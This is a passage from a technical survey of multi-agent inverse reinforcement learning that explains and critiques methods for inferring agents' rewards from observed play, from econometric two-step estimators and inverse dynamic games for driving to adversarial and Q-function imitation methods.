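The observer searches for the $\theta$ that makes these gains as small as possible. If all the gains are zero, the rewards belong to the feasible set. If the agents made mistakes or the record is short, there may be no plausible $\theta$ that brings every gain to zero, but some values come closer than others. Nekipelov and colleagues did this with one parameter, searching for the click value that gave an advertiser the least regret.

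The largest $G_i$ is the exploitability of the recorded policy. A reward of zero everywhere still fits perfectly, so the observer has to know part of the reward, such as a firm's revenue, or fix the size of the reward weights in advance.

### Estimating rewards without solving the game

Economists developed such methods to study firms that enter markets, invest and leave. *Estimating Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition* (Bajari, Benkard and Levin, 2007) describes a two-step method that estimates firms' costs without solving the game. The alternative is to guess the costs, solve the game, compare the predicted play with the record, and repeat with a better guess. Solving such a game even once can be prohibitively slow, and the game may have many equilibria for each guess.

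In the first step, the observer estimates how the firms' actions depend on the state, and how the state changes. Firms in the same state may act differently because each has a private shock, such as a repair that raises its costs that year. For a choice like investment, Bajari and colleagues assume that a firm with a higher shock invests more. So if a firm invests more than 90% of firms would in the same state, its shock must be at the 90th percentile. In equilibrium, firms predict one another's behaviour correctly, so the estimated policies also describe what each firm expects its rivals to do.

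In the second step, the observer simulates the market many times under the estimated policies and averages one firm's discounted profits. The observer then changes that firm's policy slightly, leaves its rivals' policies alone, and simulates again. If $g_k(\theta)$ is the value of the estimated policy minus the value of the $k$th alternative, equilibrium requires $g_k(\theta)\ge 0$. The estimate is the $\theta$ that minimises the squared violations:

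$$Q(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(\min\{g_k(\theta),\,0\}\big)^2.$$

Suppose a firm's observed policy earns a discounted revenue of 100 and adds 20 units of capacity, at an unknown cost $c$ per unit. A more aggressive policy would earn 110 and add 25 units. The firm didn't choose it, so $100-20c\ge110-25c$, or $c\ge2$. A more cautious policy would earn 85 and add 15 units, which gives $c\le3$. If a third alternative would earn 108 and add 22 units, then $c\ge4$, and no cost satisfies all three conditions. The cost that minimizes the sum of squared violations is then $c\approx3.14$.

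The simulations in this example don't depend on $c$. They produce total revenue and total capacity added, and the observer can multiply the added capacity by any candidate cost. Bajari and colleagues use this shortcut whenever profits are linear in the unknown parameters, so they can simulate each policy once instead of once for every guess of the parameters.

They also tested the method on simulated data from a single manager who decides when to replace a machine. The true replacement cost was 4. With 400 observations, the estimates averaged 4.02 with a standard error of 0.53, but with 50 observations they averaged 3.57 with a standard error of 2.35. Noise in the estimated policies biases the second step when data are scarce.

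### One equilibrium, and something that moves only the rivals

The method doesn't require knowledge of the game's other equilibria, but all the data must come from the same equilibrium. Suppose that in half the towns driver 1 always goes first at the junction, and in the other half driver 2 does. An observer who pools the towns' data and estimates each driver's policy separately will conclude that each driver goes with a probability of 50% when both are at the line. If crossing gives a reward of 1, this policy is an equilibrium only if a collision gives a reward of about +0.64. The observer would therefore infer that drivers find collisions rewarding, even though the data contain no collisions. Estimating a separate policy for each town would solve the problem, but requires much more data.

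Even with a single equilibrium and unlimited data, many values of $\theta$ may satisfy all the inequalities. To narrow them down, the observer needs to see rivals' behaviour change while a firm's own profits from each outcome stay the same, as in Liu and Lin's study of market entry.

Suppose a firm that burns gas earns $a$ when it is alone in a market, $b$ when a rival is there too, and nothing if it stays out. The rival burns coal and enters half the time when coal is cheap and a fifth of the time when coal is expensive. If the firm's choices imply an average profit of 4 from entering when coal is cheap, then $a+b=8$. This is true if the rival has no effect on the firm's profit, with $a=b=4$, but also if the rival's presence causes the firm to lose money. If the firm's choices also imply an average profit of 7 from entering when coal is expensive, then $0.8a+0.2b=7$, and the only solution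 to both equations is $a=9$ and $b=-1$.

This works because the price of coal affects the rival's behaviour but not $a$ or $b$. Economists call this assumption an exclusion restriction. If the firm burned coal too, expensive coal would add two unknown profits along with the new equation. Bajari and colleagues point out that, unless one assumes a particular form for profits, identification in games requires state variables that affect some firms' profits but not others'. In the two-room prisoner's dilemma, the assumption that the same actions give the same rewards in both rooms plays the same role.

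Without such a variable, Bajari and colleagues report every $\theta$ whose squared violations are within a small tolerance of the minimum, which gives a range of possible costs instead of a single estimate.

### What it costs to open a cement plant

*The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) uses the two-step method to study how much the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act raised the cost of entering the cement industry. The amendments required new cement plants to go through an additional environmental certification. Nobody records the entry cost for the many firms that consider building a plant and decide not to.

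Ryan first estimated demand and production costs from prices, output and capacity in 27 regional markets between 1980 and 1999. He then estimated the firms' policies. In his model, a firm keeps its capacity fixed until it is far from a target, then jumps to the target. The probabilities of entry and exit depend on the capacity already in the market and on whether the year is after 1990. He created 1,250 alternative policies by adding noise to the estimated ones, and searched for the costs that left firms least to gain by switching to them. A cost of zero doesn't fit, because firms that could invest for free would have expanded without limit to earn more revenue. Finally, he simulated what a new plant would be worth and found the distribution of entry costs that best explained how often firms entered.

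| | Before 1990 | After 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Average fixed cost of entry | $182.6 million | $223.3 million |
| Cost per ton of added capacity | $230 | $238 |
| Chance of an entry cost below $10 million | 4.5% | 1.4% |

Ryan had no data on investment spending, yet his estimates of the cost of capacity are close to an accounting figure of about $200 per ton. This is encouraging, but it isn't a fully independent check, because he chose among demand models partly by rejecting those that implied a modern plant would cost several billion dollars.

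The entry cost estimate is less reliable. The estimated average rose by about $41 million, with a standard error of about $21 million, while industry sources put the cost of the new certification at $5 million to $10 million. The data contain 15 entries before the amendments and 4 after. Any factor missing from the model that discouraged firms from building plants after 1990 would raise the estimated entry cost.

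Ryan also assumed that firms play the same equilibrium in every market, since he had too little data to estimate policies market by market. To calculate the effect on welfare, he had to solve the game under the old and new costs, and he acknowledges that its equilibrium may not be unique. He puts the loss to producers and consumers at between $810 million and $3.2 billion, not counting any benefit from cleaner air. Existing firms gained because fewer competitors entered, whereas a static calculation, which holds the number of firms fixed, would have shown them losing. In *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2012) later studied carbon regulation in the same industry.

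### Searching for the most profitable deviation

Alternatives drawn at random may miss the deviation that would have gained an agent the most. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, search for that deviation and for the rewards at the same time:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\pi'}\ \sum_i\Big[V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\hat\pi_{-i})}(\theta)-V_i^{\hat\pi}(\theta)\Big].$$

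Their algorithm repeatedly adjusts each agent's deviation to increase that agent's gain, and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the total gain. Each agent deviates alone while the others keep to the recorded play.

In a one-shot game with finitely many actions and rewards linear in $\theta$, this procedure reliably finds the minimum. Each possible deviation gives a linear condition on $\theta$, like $c\ge2$ in the investment example, so the feasible parameters form a convex set and the search can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. Goktas and colleagues point out that this can be true even when the game's equilibria don't form a convex set. Getting the total gain within $\varepsilon$ of zero takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps.

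Markov games are harder because an agent's value isn't a concave function of its policy. But once the other agents' policies are fixed, the agent faces a single-agent problem. If that problem is finite and play can start in any state, a policy that no small change can improve is optimal. Goktas and colleagues use a general version of this property to prove that their algorithm takes polynomial time. The algorithm needs a simulator that returns rewards, transition probabilities and their gradients. The number of steps in the guarantee grows like $1/\varepsilon^{10}$, so halving the error $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by about a thousand.

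The guarantee also requires access to the equilibrium policies. If the observer has only samples of play, the algorithm must find both rewards and policies, so that simulated play resembles the samples and no agent gains much by deviating. This includes the hard problem of computing an equilibrium, and Goktas and colleagues prove only that the search reaches a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, though it may be far from the best solution.

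Another drawback is that their measure of resemblance, the average squared difference between a simulated observation and an independent recorded one, favours models that are less random than the agents. If an agent plays A 70% of the time and the observer codes the actions as 1 and 0, a model that also plays A 70% of the time scores 0.42, while a model that always plays A gets a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.30.

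Goktas and colleagues used 500 simulated markets of each type to test the version that observes the equilibrium. The task was to recover buyers' budgets from prices and purchases, and a harder task was to recover their tastes as well. The table shows results for the harder task.

| How buyers value goods | Parameters recovered | Average remaining gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|
| Goods can replace one another | 12% | 0.0119 |
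| Fixed share of spending on each good | 99.6% | 0.0004 |
| Goods useful only in fixed proportions | 1% | 0.1949 |

In the first row, the inferred parameters explain the purchases almost perfectly but are usually wrong. Buyers who can replace one good with another mostly buy whichever offers better value, so a purchase shows which good they prefer at those prices but not by how much. A buyer who spends a fixed share on each good reveals that share directly. The recovery rates are probably too high, because the program stopped as soon as its estimate came within about 10% of the true parameters, which a real observer couldn't know.

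The test on real data used hourly prices and total demand in the Spanish electricity market. Goktas and colleagues modelled sellers who set prices for today and tomorrow, and consumers who decide how much to buy. The fitted game predicted prices with half the mean squared error of ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates from past values. They report the best of five runs. The final training data run to December 2018, but the test period starts in January 2018, so if both dates are right, the models were trained on a year of the test data. Nobody knows the consumers' true rewards, so good price forecasts don't confirm that the inferred rewards are correct.

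### Cars and robots

A car's position, speed and steering angle vary continuously, so an observer can use calculus instead of listing deviations. Control engineers call the problem of inferring agents' objectives in this setting an inverse dynamic game, and they usually work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. If a driver's action is the best response, the derivative of the driver's total cost with respect to that action is zero, which gives an equation in the cost weights.

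Suppose a driver would like to travel at 30 metres per second but also wants to match the car ahead, which is doing 20. The cost of driving at speed $u$ is

$$w_1(u-30)^2+w_2(u-20)^2.$$

If the driver chooses 26, the derivative is zero when $-4w_1+6w_2=0$, so $w_1$ is 1.5 times $w_2$. A longer recording gives one such equation for each control at each moment, with extra terms for the effect on later costs. The observer fixes the overall size of the weights and chooses those that come closest to satisfying all the equations. If there are limits, such as the edge of the road, the equations become the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which add a term for each limit. These equations are necessary for a best response but not always sufficient, because the derivative can also be zero at an action that is better than nearby actions but not the best overall.

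The approach is very sensitive to measurement error. If a camera measures the car's position every tenth of a second, errors of 10 centimetres in opposite directions in two consecutive measurements put the speed off by 2 metres per second. The observer might then record a speed of 28 instead of 26 and conclude that $w_1$ is four times $w_2$.

*Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations* (2021) addresses this by estimating the trajectory and the cost weights together. In simplified form, if $y$ stands for the measurements, $x$ and $u$ for the true states and controls, and $J_i$ for agent $i$'s total cost, the problem is

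$$\max_{\theta,\,x,\,u}\ p(y\mid x,u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla_{u_i}J_i(x,u;\theta)=0\ \text{ for every agent } i.$$

The derivative includes the effect of agent $i$'s controls on later states. The constraint requires the whole trajectory to be an equilibrium under one set of weights. A car that jerks ten times a second wouldn't satisfy it under any sensible weights, so the fit treats the jerks as measurement error. The constraint can also fill in speeds that the sensors didn't record. In simulations, this method was more robust to noise and missing measurements than methods that estimate the trajectory first and then the weights.

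In *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations*, Peters and Rubies-Royo (2023) extend the approach to robots that must infer others' objectives while moving among them. The robot repeatedly fits a game to the recent past and uses the same game to predict the near future. They report that this method consistently outperformed the best existing ones.

The advantage depends on the agents being in equilibrium. If a driver brakes too late by mistake, the exact constraint means the error must be treated as sensor noise or absorbed by changing the weights. A maximum-entropy model allows for noise in the driver's own choices. In the speed example, if the probability of a speed is proportional to $\exp(-\text{cost}/\tau)$, speeds follow a bell curve with variance $\tau/(2(w_1+w_2))$. The average speed then gives the ratio of the weights, and the variance gives their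 sum relative to $\tau$.

*Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) develops methods of this kind for any number of agents, with separate versions for cooperating agents and for two kinds of Nash equilibrium. In an open-loop equilibrium, each agent commits to a whole sequence of controls, while in a feedback equilibrium, each agent's controls depend on the current state. The choice of equilibrium affects the inferred costs. A driver who edges forward to make another car brake is acting sensibly in the feedback model, but in the open-loop model the other car wouldn't react, so the same move might look like indifference to collisions. *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games* (2021) covers both predicting play from costs and inferring costs from play.

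### How much drivers care about one another

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, reduced the unknown part of each driver's reward to a single number. They borrowed it from social psychology, where researchers describe how people weigh their own reward $r_1$ against another person's reward $r_2$ by an angle $\varphi$:

$$g_1=\cos(\varphi)\,r_1+\sin(\varphi)\,r_2.$$

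A driver with an angle of 0° is selfish, one with 45° gives both rewards equal weight, and one with −45° wants to do better than the other driver. Schwarting and colleagues learned the basic rewards from recordings of human driving. For each candidate angle, they used the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions to compute an equilibrium trajectory, then judged which angles best fitted the driver's actual behavior.

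They tested the method on 92 merges onto US Highway 101. The baseline model treated other cars as moving obstacles that stay in their lanes.

| Model | Squared position error, relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Other cars as obstacles | 1.000 |
| Game between selfish drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best constant angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Game with continually updated angles | 0.753 |

Most of the improvement came from fitting the angle, and only about 5 percentage points came from modelling the merge as a game between selfish drivers. Updating the angle over time helped further, but it makes the angle harder to interpret as a measure of character. In one merge, the estimated angle implied that a driver was selfish at two seconds, more generous at five seconds as the car dropped back to open a gap, and selfish again once the other car had merged. The driver may have briefly become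 kinder, or may have realised that the other car was coming over regardless. The model cannot represent such a change in expectations, so it would treat it as a change in preferences.

A similar doubt applies to their finding that merging drivers are more competitive than the drivers already in the lane. A merging driver is about to run out of road, and if the learned rewards give this too little weight, the driver's urgency will look like competitiveness.

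The angle also depends on the units of the two rewards. If the other driver's reward were rescaled to be twice as large, the same behaviour would give an angle of about 27° instead of 45°. Schwarting and colleagues' estimates therefore rely on the learned rewards being comparable between drivers, which equilibrium play can't establish.

Even if the rewards are comparable, the angle can be estimated accurately only when the cars affect each other, because selfish and altruistic drivers behave the same way on an empty road. In a simulated merge with a true angle of 80°, the estimate was inaccurate and uncertain while the cars were far apart, quickly approached the true value as they competed for the same space, and drifted away afterwards.

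## Adversarial and Q-function methods for large games

A few weights and an angle are enough to describe two merging cars, but larger games can have too many joint actions to list a reward for each. In a video game, a squad of ten units with ten actions each has ten billion joint actions in every state. Methods for such games usually represent an agent's reward as a neural network that maps a description of the situation to a number, and they try to avoid handling all the joint actions at once.

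### One agent at a time

Fu and colleagues turned the reduction to $N$ induced single-agent problems, one for each agent, into an algorithm. The observer first estimates every agent's policy by behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the recorded action from the state. Then, for each agent, the observer simulates the others with their cloned policies and runs a single-agent inverse reinforcement learning method. The algorithm never computes an equilibrium, so it doesn't matter if the game has many equilibria.

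The single-agent method must satisfy a condition that Fu and colleagues call utility matching. Any policy that is optimal for the learned reward must earn within $\varepsilon$ of the observed policy under *every* reward in a chosen class. A learned reward of zero fails because some policies that are optimal for it would do badly under other rewards. If the condition holds for each agent, no agent could gain more than $\varepsilon$ under the learned rewards by deviating from the observed play. This follows because each agent's learned reward is in the class, so the observed policy earns within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal policy under that reward.

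For one-shot games, Fu and colleagues prove a stronger result that if each agent optimises its learned reward against the observed partners, the resulting joint policy is at most $2N\varepsilon$ more exploitable than the observed one, whatever the true rewards are. They replace the observed policies with the learned ones one at a time and show that each replacement changes an agent's reward by at most $\varepsilon$. This argument fails in most Markov games because a partner's new policy also changes which states the agent reaches.

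The stronger result is mostly about imitation, because in a one-shot game two policies can earn nearly the same under every reward only if they choose each action about equally often. The condition is also hard to meet when agents randomise. For the two agents who each play A half the time, any reward that fits makes A and B equally good, so always playing A is optimal too. But under a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, always playing A earns 1 and the observed policy earns 0.5. The method would need an extra preference for randomness to reproduce the observed behaviour.

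Cloning errors also add up. If each cloned policy is off by at most $c$ in every state, the guaranteed match worsens by up to

$$\frac{2\,r_{\max}\,N\,c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With two agents, rewards of at most 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and an error of 1%, this comes to 4, when the most an agent could ever earn is 10.

In practice the method did better than this bound suggests. Fu and colleagues tested it on Keep-Away, a simulated game in which one agent tries to reach a landmark and an adversary tries to push it away. Under the true rewards, the largest gain they found from deviating from the learned policies was 0.067, compared with 0.032 for cloning alone and 41.3 for random play. They call their method and cloning roughly equivalent. However, the first agent's average return was −6.5 with their method and −3.8 in the recordings. All equilibria of a zero-sum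 game have the same value, and Keep-Away is nearly zero-sum, so a gap this large is suspicious. Fu and colleagues searched for profitable deviations by gradually adjusting each policy, and this search may have missed some.

### New partners

The reduction learns what each action is worth on average against the partners in the record, which is a problem if the partners change. Fu and colleagues show this with Chicken, a one-shot game much like the junction, in which two drivers each swerve or go straight. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the one who goes straight gets a payoff of 1 and the other gets −1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if they crash, each gets −10. The record contains only the equilibrium in which driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight.

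| | Reward for swerving | Reward for going straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1, as inferred | 0.255 | −0.245 |
| Driver 2, as inferred | −0.233 | 0.267 |

Under the inferred rewards, driver 1 prefers to swerve and driver 2 prefers to go straight, whatever the other does. These rewards reproduce the recorded behavior perfectly, but they remove the conflict between the drivers. If two copies of driver 2 met, both would go straight, and each would lose 10 under the true rewards.

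Fu and colleagues propose a stricter requirement, player-agnostic rationality. For every possible policy of the other agents, the best return an agent can get under the learned reward must be close to the best it can get under the true one. The aim is for the learned reward to still predict the agent's behaviour when its partners change, but the condition as stated doesn't quite guarantee this. For example, a reward of 1 for action A and a reward of 1 for action B allow the same best return against any other agents, yet they lead to different actions.

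One way to identify an agent's reward is to observe the agent with many different partners. Fu and colleagues instead restrict the form of the reward enough to identify it from the recorded behavior, and they test this in simulated auctions with four bidders. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. A bidder's reward is therefore the item's value to them minus the price if they win, and zero otherwise, so only the value is unknown. They inferred player 1's reward from one auction, then lowered the rivals' average valuations by 1 and let all bidders reach a new equilibrium. The table gives player 1's average payoff.

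| How player 1 bids | Original rivals | Weaker rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Using the true reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Copying the recorded bidding rule | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Using a reward learned by a neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Using the auction's payment rule and a learned value | 0.252 | 0.458 |

Against weaker rivals, the neural network's reward was no better than copying the old bids. The reward with one unknown number lost almost nothing, but its form was exactly right because Fu and colleagues had generated the bids from the same formula. A real bidder's reward can depart from such a formula, as shown by the evidence that Bing's advertisers also value having their ads displayed.

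Other structural assumptions can serve the same purpose. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* separates what an agent wants for itself from how much it cares about the others. An observer can then generate behaviour for any level of altruism, including levels absent from the recordings.

### Imitation with a discriminator

Cloning learns each recorded action separately, and small errors can lead agents into states the record doesn't cover. Adversarial imitation, which Ho and Ermon introduced for a single agent, corrects for this by comparing whole patterns of behaviour. A neural network called the discriminator learns to distinguish recorded state-action pairs from those the current policy produces in a simulator. The policy then learns by reinforcement to produce pairs that the discriminator classifies as recorded. Training alternates between the two until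 the discriminator does no better than chance.

Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, extended this to Markov games. In the general version, each agent has its own discriminator. In a second version, a team shares one, and a third assumes that two agents have opposite rewards. The theory assumes that the learned rewards lead to a unique equilibrium. It also requires training each agent alongside the real experts, who aren't available, so in practice all the learned policies train together.

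The method needs much less data than cloning. In a task where a speaker directs a listener to a landmark, the shared-discriminator version matched the experts with 200 recorded episodes, while cloning fell short even with 400. The method also tolerated some change in the environment. Song and colleagues recorded two-legged robots carrying a plank over flat ground, then trained imitators on bumpy ground with lighter weights. With ten recordings, robots trained by cloning failed 39.8% of the time, and those trained adversarially failed 26.2% of the time.

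But the discriminator doesn't provide a usable reward. Suppose a recorded driver goes nine times out of ten in some state, and the current policy goes half the time. The best discriminator gives "go" a probability of $0.9/(0.9+0.5) \approx 64\%$ of coming from the record, and "wait" about 17%. These scores push the policy towards going. Once the policy also goes nine times out of ten, both scores are 50%, so the discriminator contains no information about what the driver prefers.

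### An equilibrium of repeated responses

Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward remains at the end. They began with a new solution concept, the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. In a one-shot game, imagine that the agents take turns revising their actions before play. When it is agent $i$'s turn, it sees the others' current actions $a_{-i}$ and picks its own with probability

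$$P_i(a_i\mid a_{-i})=\frac{\exp\big(r_i(a_i,a_{-i})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{a_i'}\exp\big(r_i(a_i',a_{-i})/\tau\big)}.$$

In the equilibrium that Yu and colleagues use, agents take turns choosing a new action at random, and an action is more likely to be chosen if it earns more reward given the other agents' current actions. If the agents keep doing this, the frequency of each joint action settles down, and these long-run frequencies are the equilibrium. In a Markov game with a fixed number of steps, Yu and colleagues work backwards from the last step and replace the reward with a long-run value that includes future entropy bonuses.

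The formula resembles the one for logit equilibrium, but here an agent responds to the others' actual actions instead of their average behaviour. When $\tau=0.5$, the two agents who each gain 2 by matching have three logit equilibria but only one equilibrium under the new concept, in which each agent plays A half the time and they match in 98% of rounds.

To fit rewards to a record, an observer would like to choose the ones that make the recorded joint actions most likely. The long-run frequencies usually have no formula, however, so Yu and colleagues maximise a pseudolikelihood instead:

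$$\max_{\omega}\ \sum_t\sum_i \log \pi_i\big(a_i^t\mid a_{-i}^t,s_t;\,\omega_i\big),$$

where $\omega_i$ stands for the parameters of agent $i$'s reward. Each term asks how likely agent $i$'s action was, given what the others did at the same moment. Computing it involves comparing only agent $i$'s own actions. With five agents and five actions each, that means five comparisons among five actions instead of one among 3,125.

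This works very well for the matching agents. When the partner plays A, an agent plays A 98.2% of the time, so it gains $0.5\ln(0.982/0.018)=2$ from matching. The partner plays B just as often, which gives the same estimate for B.

Yu and colleagues prove that, as the dataset grows, maximizing the pseudolikelihood gives the same rewards as maximizing the full likelihood. The proof assumes that the turn-taking probabilities are all consistent with a single joint distribution, which is true if the agents share a reward but not in general. For example, if agent 1 wants to match, agent 2 wants to differ, and agent 2 always revises last, they end up with different actions 98% of the time, and under the pseudolikelihood both would appear to want to differ. If they revise in random order, they match half the time, and both appear not to care whether they match. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the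 inconsistency and expect it to be small when the probabilities come from a large dataset, but it isn't small in a game of pure conflict like this one.

The inference also goes wrong if the agents choose independently. Suppose the matching agents are in the logit equilibrium where each plays A 98% of the time. Agent 1 then plays A equally often whether its partner plays A or B. Fitting the pseudolikelihood would give agent 1 a preference for A of about 1.9 whatever its partner plays, and would entirely miss its wish to match.

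### Training rewards and policies together

Large games have too many possible trajectories to compute even the pseudolikelihood exactly, so Yu and colleagues approximate it with a discriminator for each agent:

$$D_i=\frac{\exp(f_i)}{\exp(f_i)+q_i(a_i\mid s)},\qquad f_i=g_i(s,a)+\gamma h_i(s')-h_i(s).$$

Here $q_i$ is agent $i$'s current policy, $g_i$ is the reward estimate, and $h_i$ is a potential meant to absorb reward shaping. Training starts from cloned policies. The agents play episodes in a simulator, and each discriminator adjusts $g_i$ and $h_i$ to separate these episodes from the recorded ones. Each policy then improves by reinforcement learning, using either $g_i$ or $f_i-\log q_i$ as its reward. These steps repeat until the policies stop changing.

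At the end of training, the discriminator again outputs 50%, but this now requires $\exp(f_i)=q_i$. For the driver who goes nine times out of ten, $f$ is $\ln 0.9$ for going and $\ln 0.1$ for waiting, a difference of about 2.2. Maximum-entropy inference gave the same preference from the same frequencies, in units of the noise parameter. So $f$ retains the information that ordinary adversarial imitation loses.

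The potential $h_i$ makes it possible to separate the reward from shaping but doesn't guarantee it. Since $g_i$ can depend on actions, the network could fit equally well with $h_i = 0$ and $g_i = f_i$. The policies choose actions independently given the state, so once they match the recorded behavior, $f_i$ equals $\log q_i(a_i\mid s)$ and doesn't depend on the other agents' actions. If an agent cares about its partner's simultaneous action, training to convergence would remove that preference from the learned reward. Preferences about the other agents' positions can survive, because positions are part of the state.

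Yu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks in which agents move around a plane, using 200 recorded episodes of 50 steps each. The tasks were navigation, in which three agents try to cover three landmarks; the speaker and listener task; and Keep-Away. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports linear and rank correlations between learned and true rewards. The baseline is Song and colleagues' method, with the discriminator's output treated as a reward.

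| Task | Linear: baseline | Linear: Yu and colleagues | Rank: baseline | Rank: Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.556 | 0.882 | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Speaker and listener | 0.612 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| Keep-Away, average of both players | 0.445 | 0.694 | 0.538 | 0.721 |

In navigation, the baseline's correlation started high and fell sharply during training, while the new method's stayed high, as the theory predicts. Yu and colleagues also report that the learned rewards of teammates were highly correlated, although the algorithm had no information that they were a team. The new method also produced better policies. In navigation, the experts' average return was −43.2, compared with −47.5 for imitators trained with the new method and −52.8 for those trained with the baseline.

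The Keep-Away result is weaker than it looks because a linear correlation of 0.694 means that the learned reward accounts for only about half the variation in the true one. The correlations also come from the same game with the same kinds of players, so they don't show whether the learned rewards would work with new partners, a test that the auction bidders' neural network failed. And Yu and colleagues trained the experts with a standard multi-agent learning algorithm, so the recorded play may not have been the kind of equilibrium they assume.

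Both adversarial methods need a simulator in which all the agents can interact. They treat the simulator as a black box, so they don't require explicit transition probabilities. However, recordings of real drivers or animals don't include a simulator.

Training can also be unstable, because each agent's reward and its partners keep changing at the same time. A discriminator that takes a whole road as input may give a low score to a car that drives realistically because two cars nearby are driving strangely. *DecompGAIL* (2025) imitates traffic by building each car's reward from separately weighted parts and then adding rewards from neighbouring cars. This may produce more realistic traffic, but the resulting reward is a training signal and not an estimate of what the driver wants.

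### Reading the reward from a Q-function

A newer family of methods avoids the contest between policy and discriminator by learning a single function. For one agent with $\tau=1$, the logit formulas turn any long-run action values $Q(s,a)$ into a policy, a state value $V(s)=\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}$ and a reward $Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. An observer can therefore search over $Q$ alone and calculate the reward at the end. The single-agent method IQ-Learn looks for the $Q$ that maximises

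$$J(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{record}}\big[Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

The first term is the average reward that $Q$ implies for the recorded actions, and the second is the value of the starting state. For a complete record, the future values cancel along each trajectory, which leaves the average of $Q(s,a)-V(s)$. This equals the average log-probability of the recorded actions, so without further terms the method is a form of behavioural cloning.

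The ambiguity from potential shaping remains, since shaping changes neither the policy nor $J$. In practice, the method includes a penalty that keeps rewards from growing without limit. This penalty and the structure of the neural network influence which reward the method learns.

Bui, Mai and Nguyen, in *Inverse Factorized Soft Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning*, adapted the idea to teams whose members each see only part of the state. A single $Q$ for the team would require a sum over all joint actions. Instead, each agent has its own $Q_i$, which depends on its own observations and actions, and two further networks combine the agents' values into team values. These networks take the full state as input during training, and their weights are never negative, so raising one agent's value cannot lower the team's. After training, each agent acts using only its own $Q_i$.

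Bui and colleagues prove that the training objective is concave in the agents' $Q$-values, so any local maximum over those values is also a global one. But training adjusts the weights of the neural networks that compute the values, and the guarantee doesn't extend to those weights. They also say the solution is unique, but this can't hold for every network they allow, because if the team's value is a simple sum, adding a constant to all of an agent's $Q$-values leaves the objective unchanged.

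*Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2023) gives detailed results for an earlier version, which combined local rewards instead of local $Q$-values. It trained imitators on up to 4,096 recorded episodes of randomised battles from the strategy game StarCraft II and of Gold Miner, a game in which two teams compete to collect gold. The opponents followed fixed policies. The table gives the share of games won.

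| Method | StarCraft, 5 Protoss units a side | StarCraft, 10 Terran units a side | Gold Miner, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded experts | 87% | 82% | 70% |
| Behavioural cloning | 20% | 5% | 13% |
| Separate $Q$-function for each agent | 25% | 15% | 6% |
| Fixed reward of 1 for recorded actions | 46% | 0% | 18% |
| Song and colleagues' adversarial method | 41% | 1% | 20% |
| Combined $Q$-functions | 63% | 54% | 25% |

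Combining the agents' values helps, since separate $Q$-functions did much worse. The adversarial method's fall from 41% to 1% fits its reputation for unreliable training. Bui and colleagues did not test Yu and colleagues' adversarial method because they considered it similar enough to the one they tested.

The fourth row shows why good imitation should not be treated as evidence of a correct reward. That method gives agents a reward of 1 for any recorded action and 0 for any other, which is obviously not what the experts wanted, yet it won 46% of the Protoss battles and beat the adversarial method. Bui and colleagues measured how well the agents played, not whether the local rewards resembled the true one. Li and colleagues (2025) built another method on IQ-Learn in *Multi-Agent Imitation by Learning and Sampling from Factorized Soft Q-Function*. One version needs no simulator, and they report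 better results than the baselines on the same games and on simulated robots.

These methods suit teams, but Haynam and colleagues let each agent have its own reward, including rewards that conflict. For each agent, they learn a critic, a network that estimates $Q_i$ for joint actions, and average it over the other agents' policies to get $\bar Q_i(s,a_i)$. The averaged critic replaces $Q$ in the single-agent method, so agent $i$ chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp(\bar Q_i)$, and the observer can recover a reward as before. This again reduces the game to single-agent problems, but the policies and rewards now come from the same function, and the other agents' policies improve during training.

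Haynam and colleagues estimate the average $\bar Q_i$ from a single sample of the others' actions, which biases the estimate of $V$ because $V$ is not linear in $\bar Q_i$. Suppose the other driver is equally likely to wait or go. Going is worth 2 if the other driver waits and 0 if the other driver goes, and waiting is always worth 1. The average value of going is 1, so $V=\log(e+e)\approx1.69$. A single sample gives 2.31 half the time and 1.31 the other half, which averages 1.81. The error is small here but grows when the others' actions have a larger effect on the agent's values.

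They compared the method with earlier ones, including Yu and colleagues', in a game called Gems, in the cooking game Overcooked and in a driving simulator. They report that it improved average reward, sample efficiency and reward recovery, often by more than two to five times. All the experts were simulated. The network still has to extrapolate for actions that a partner never takes.

### Very large populations

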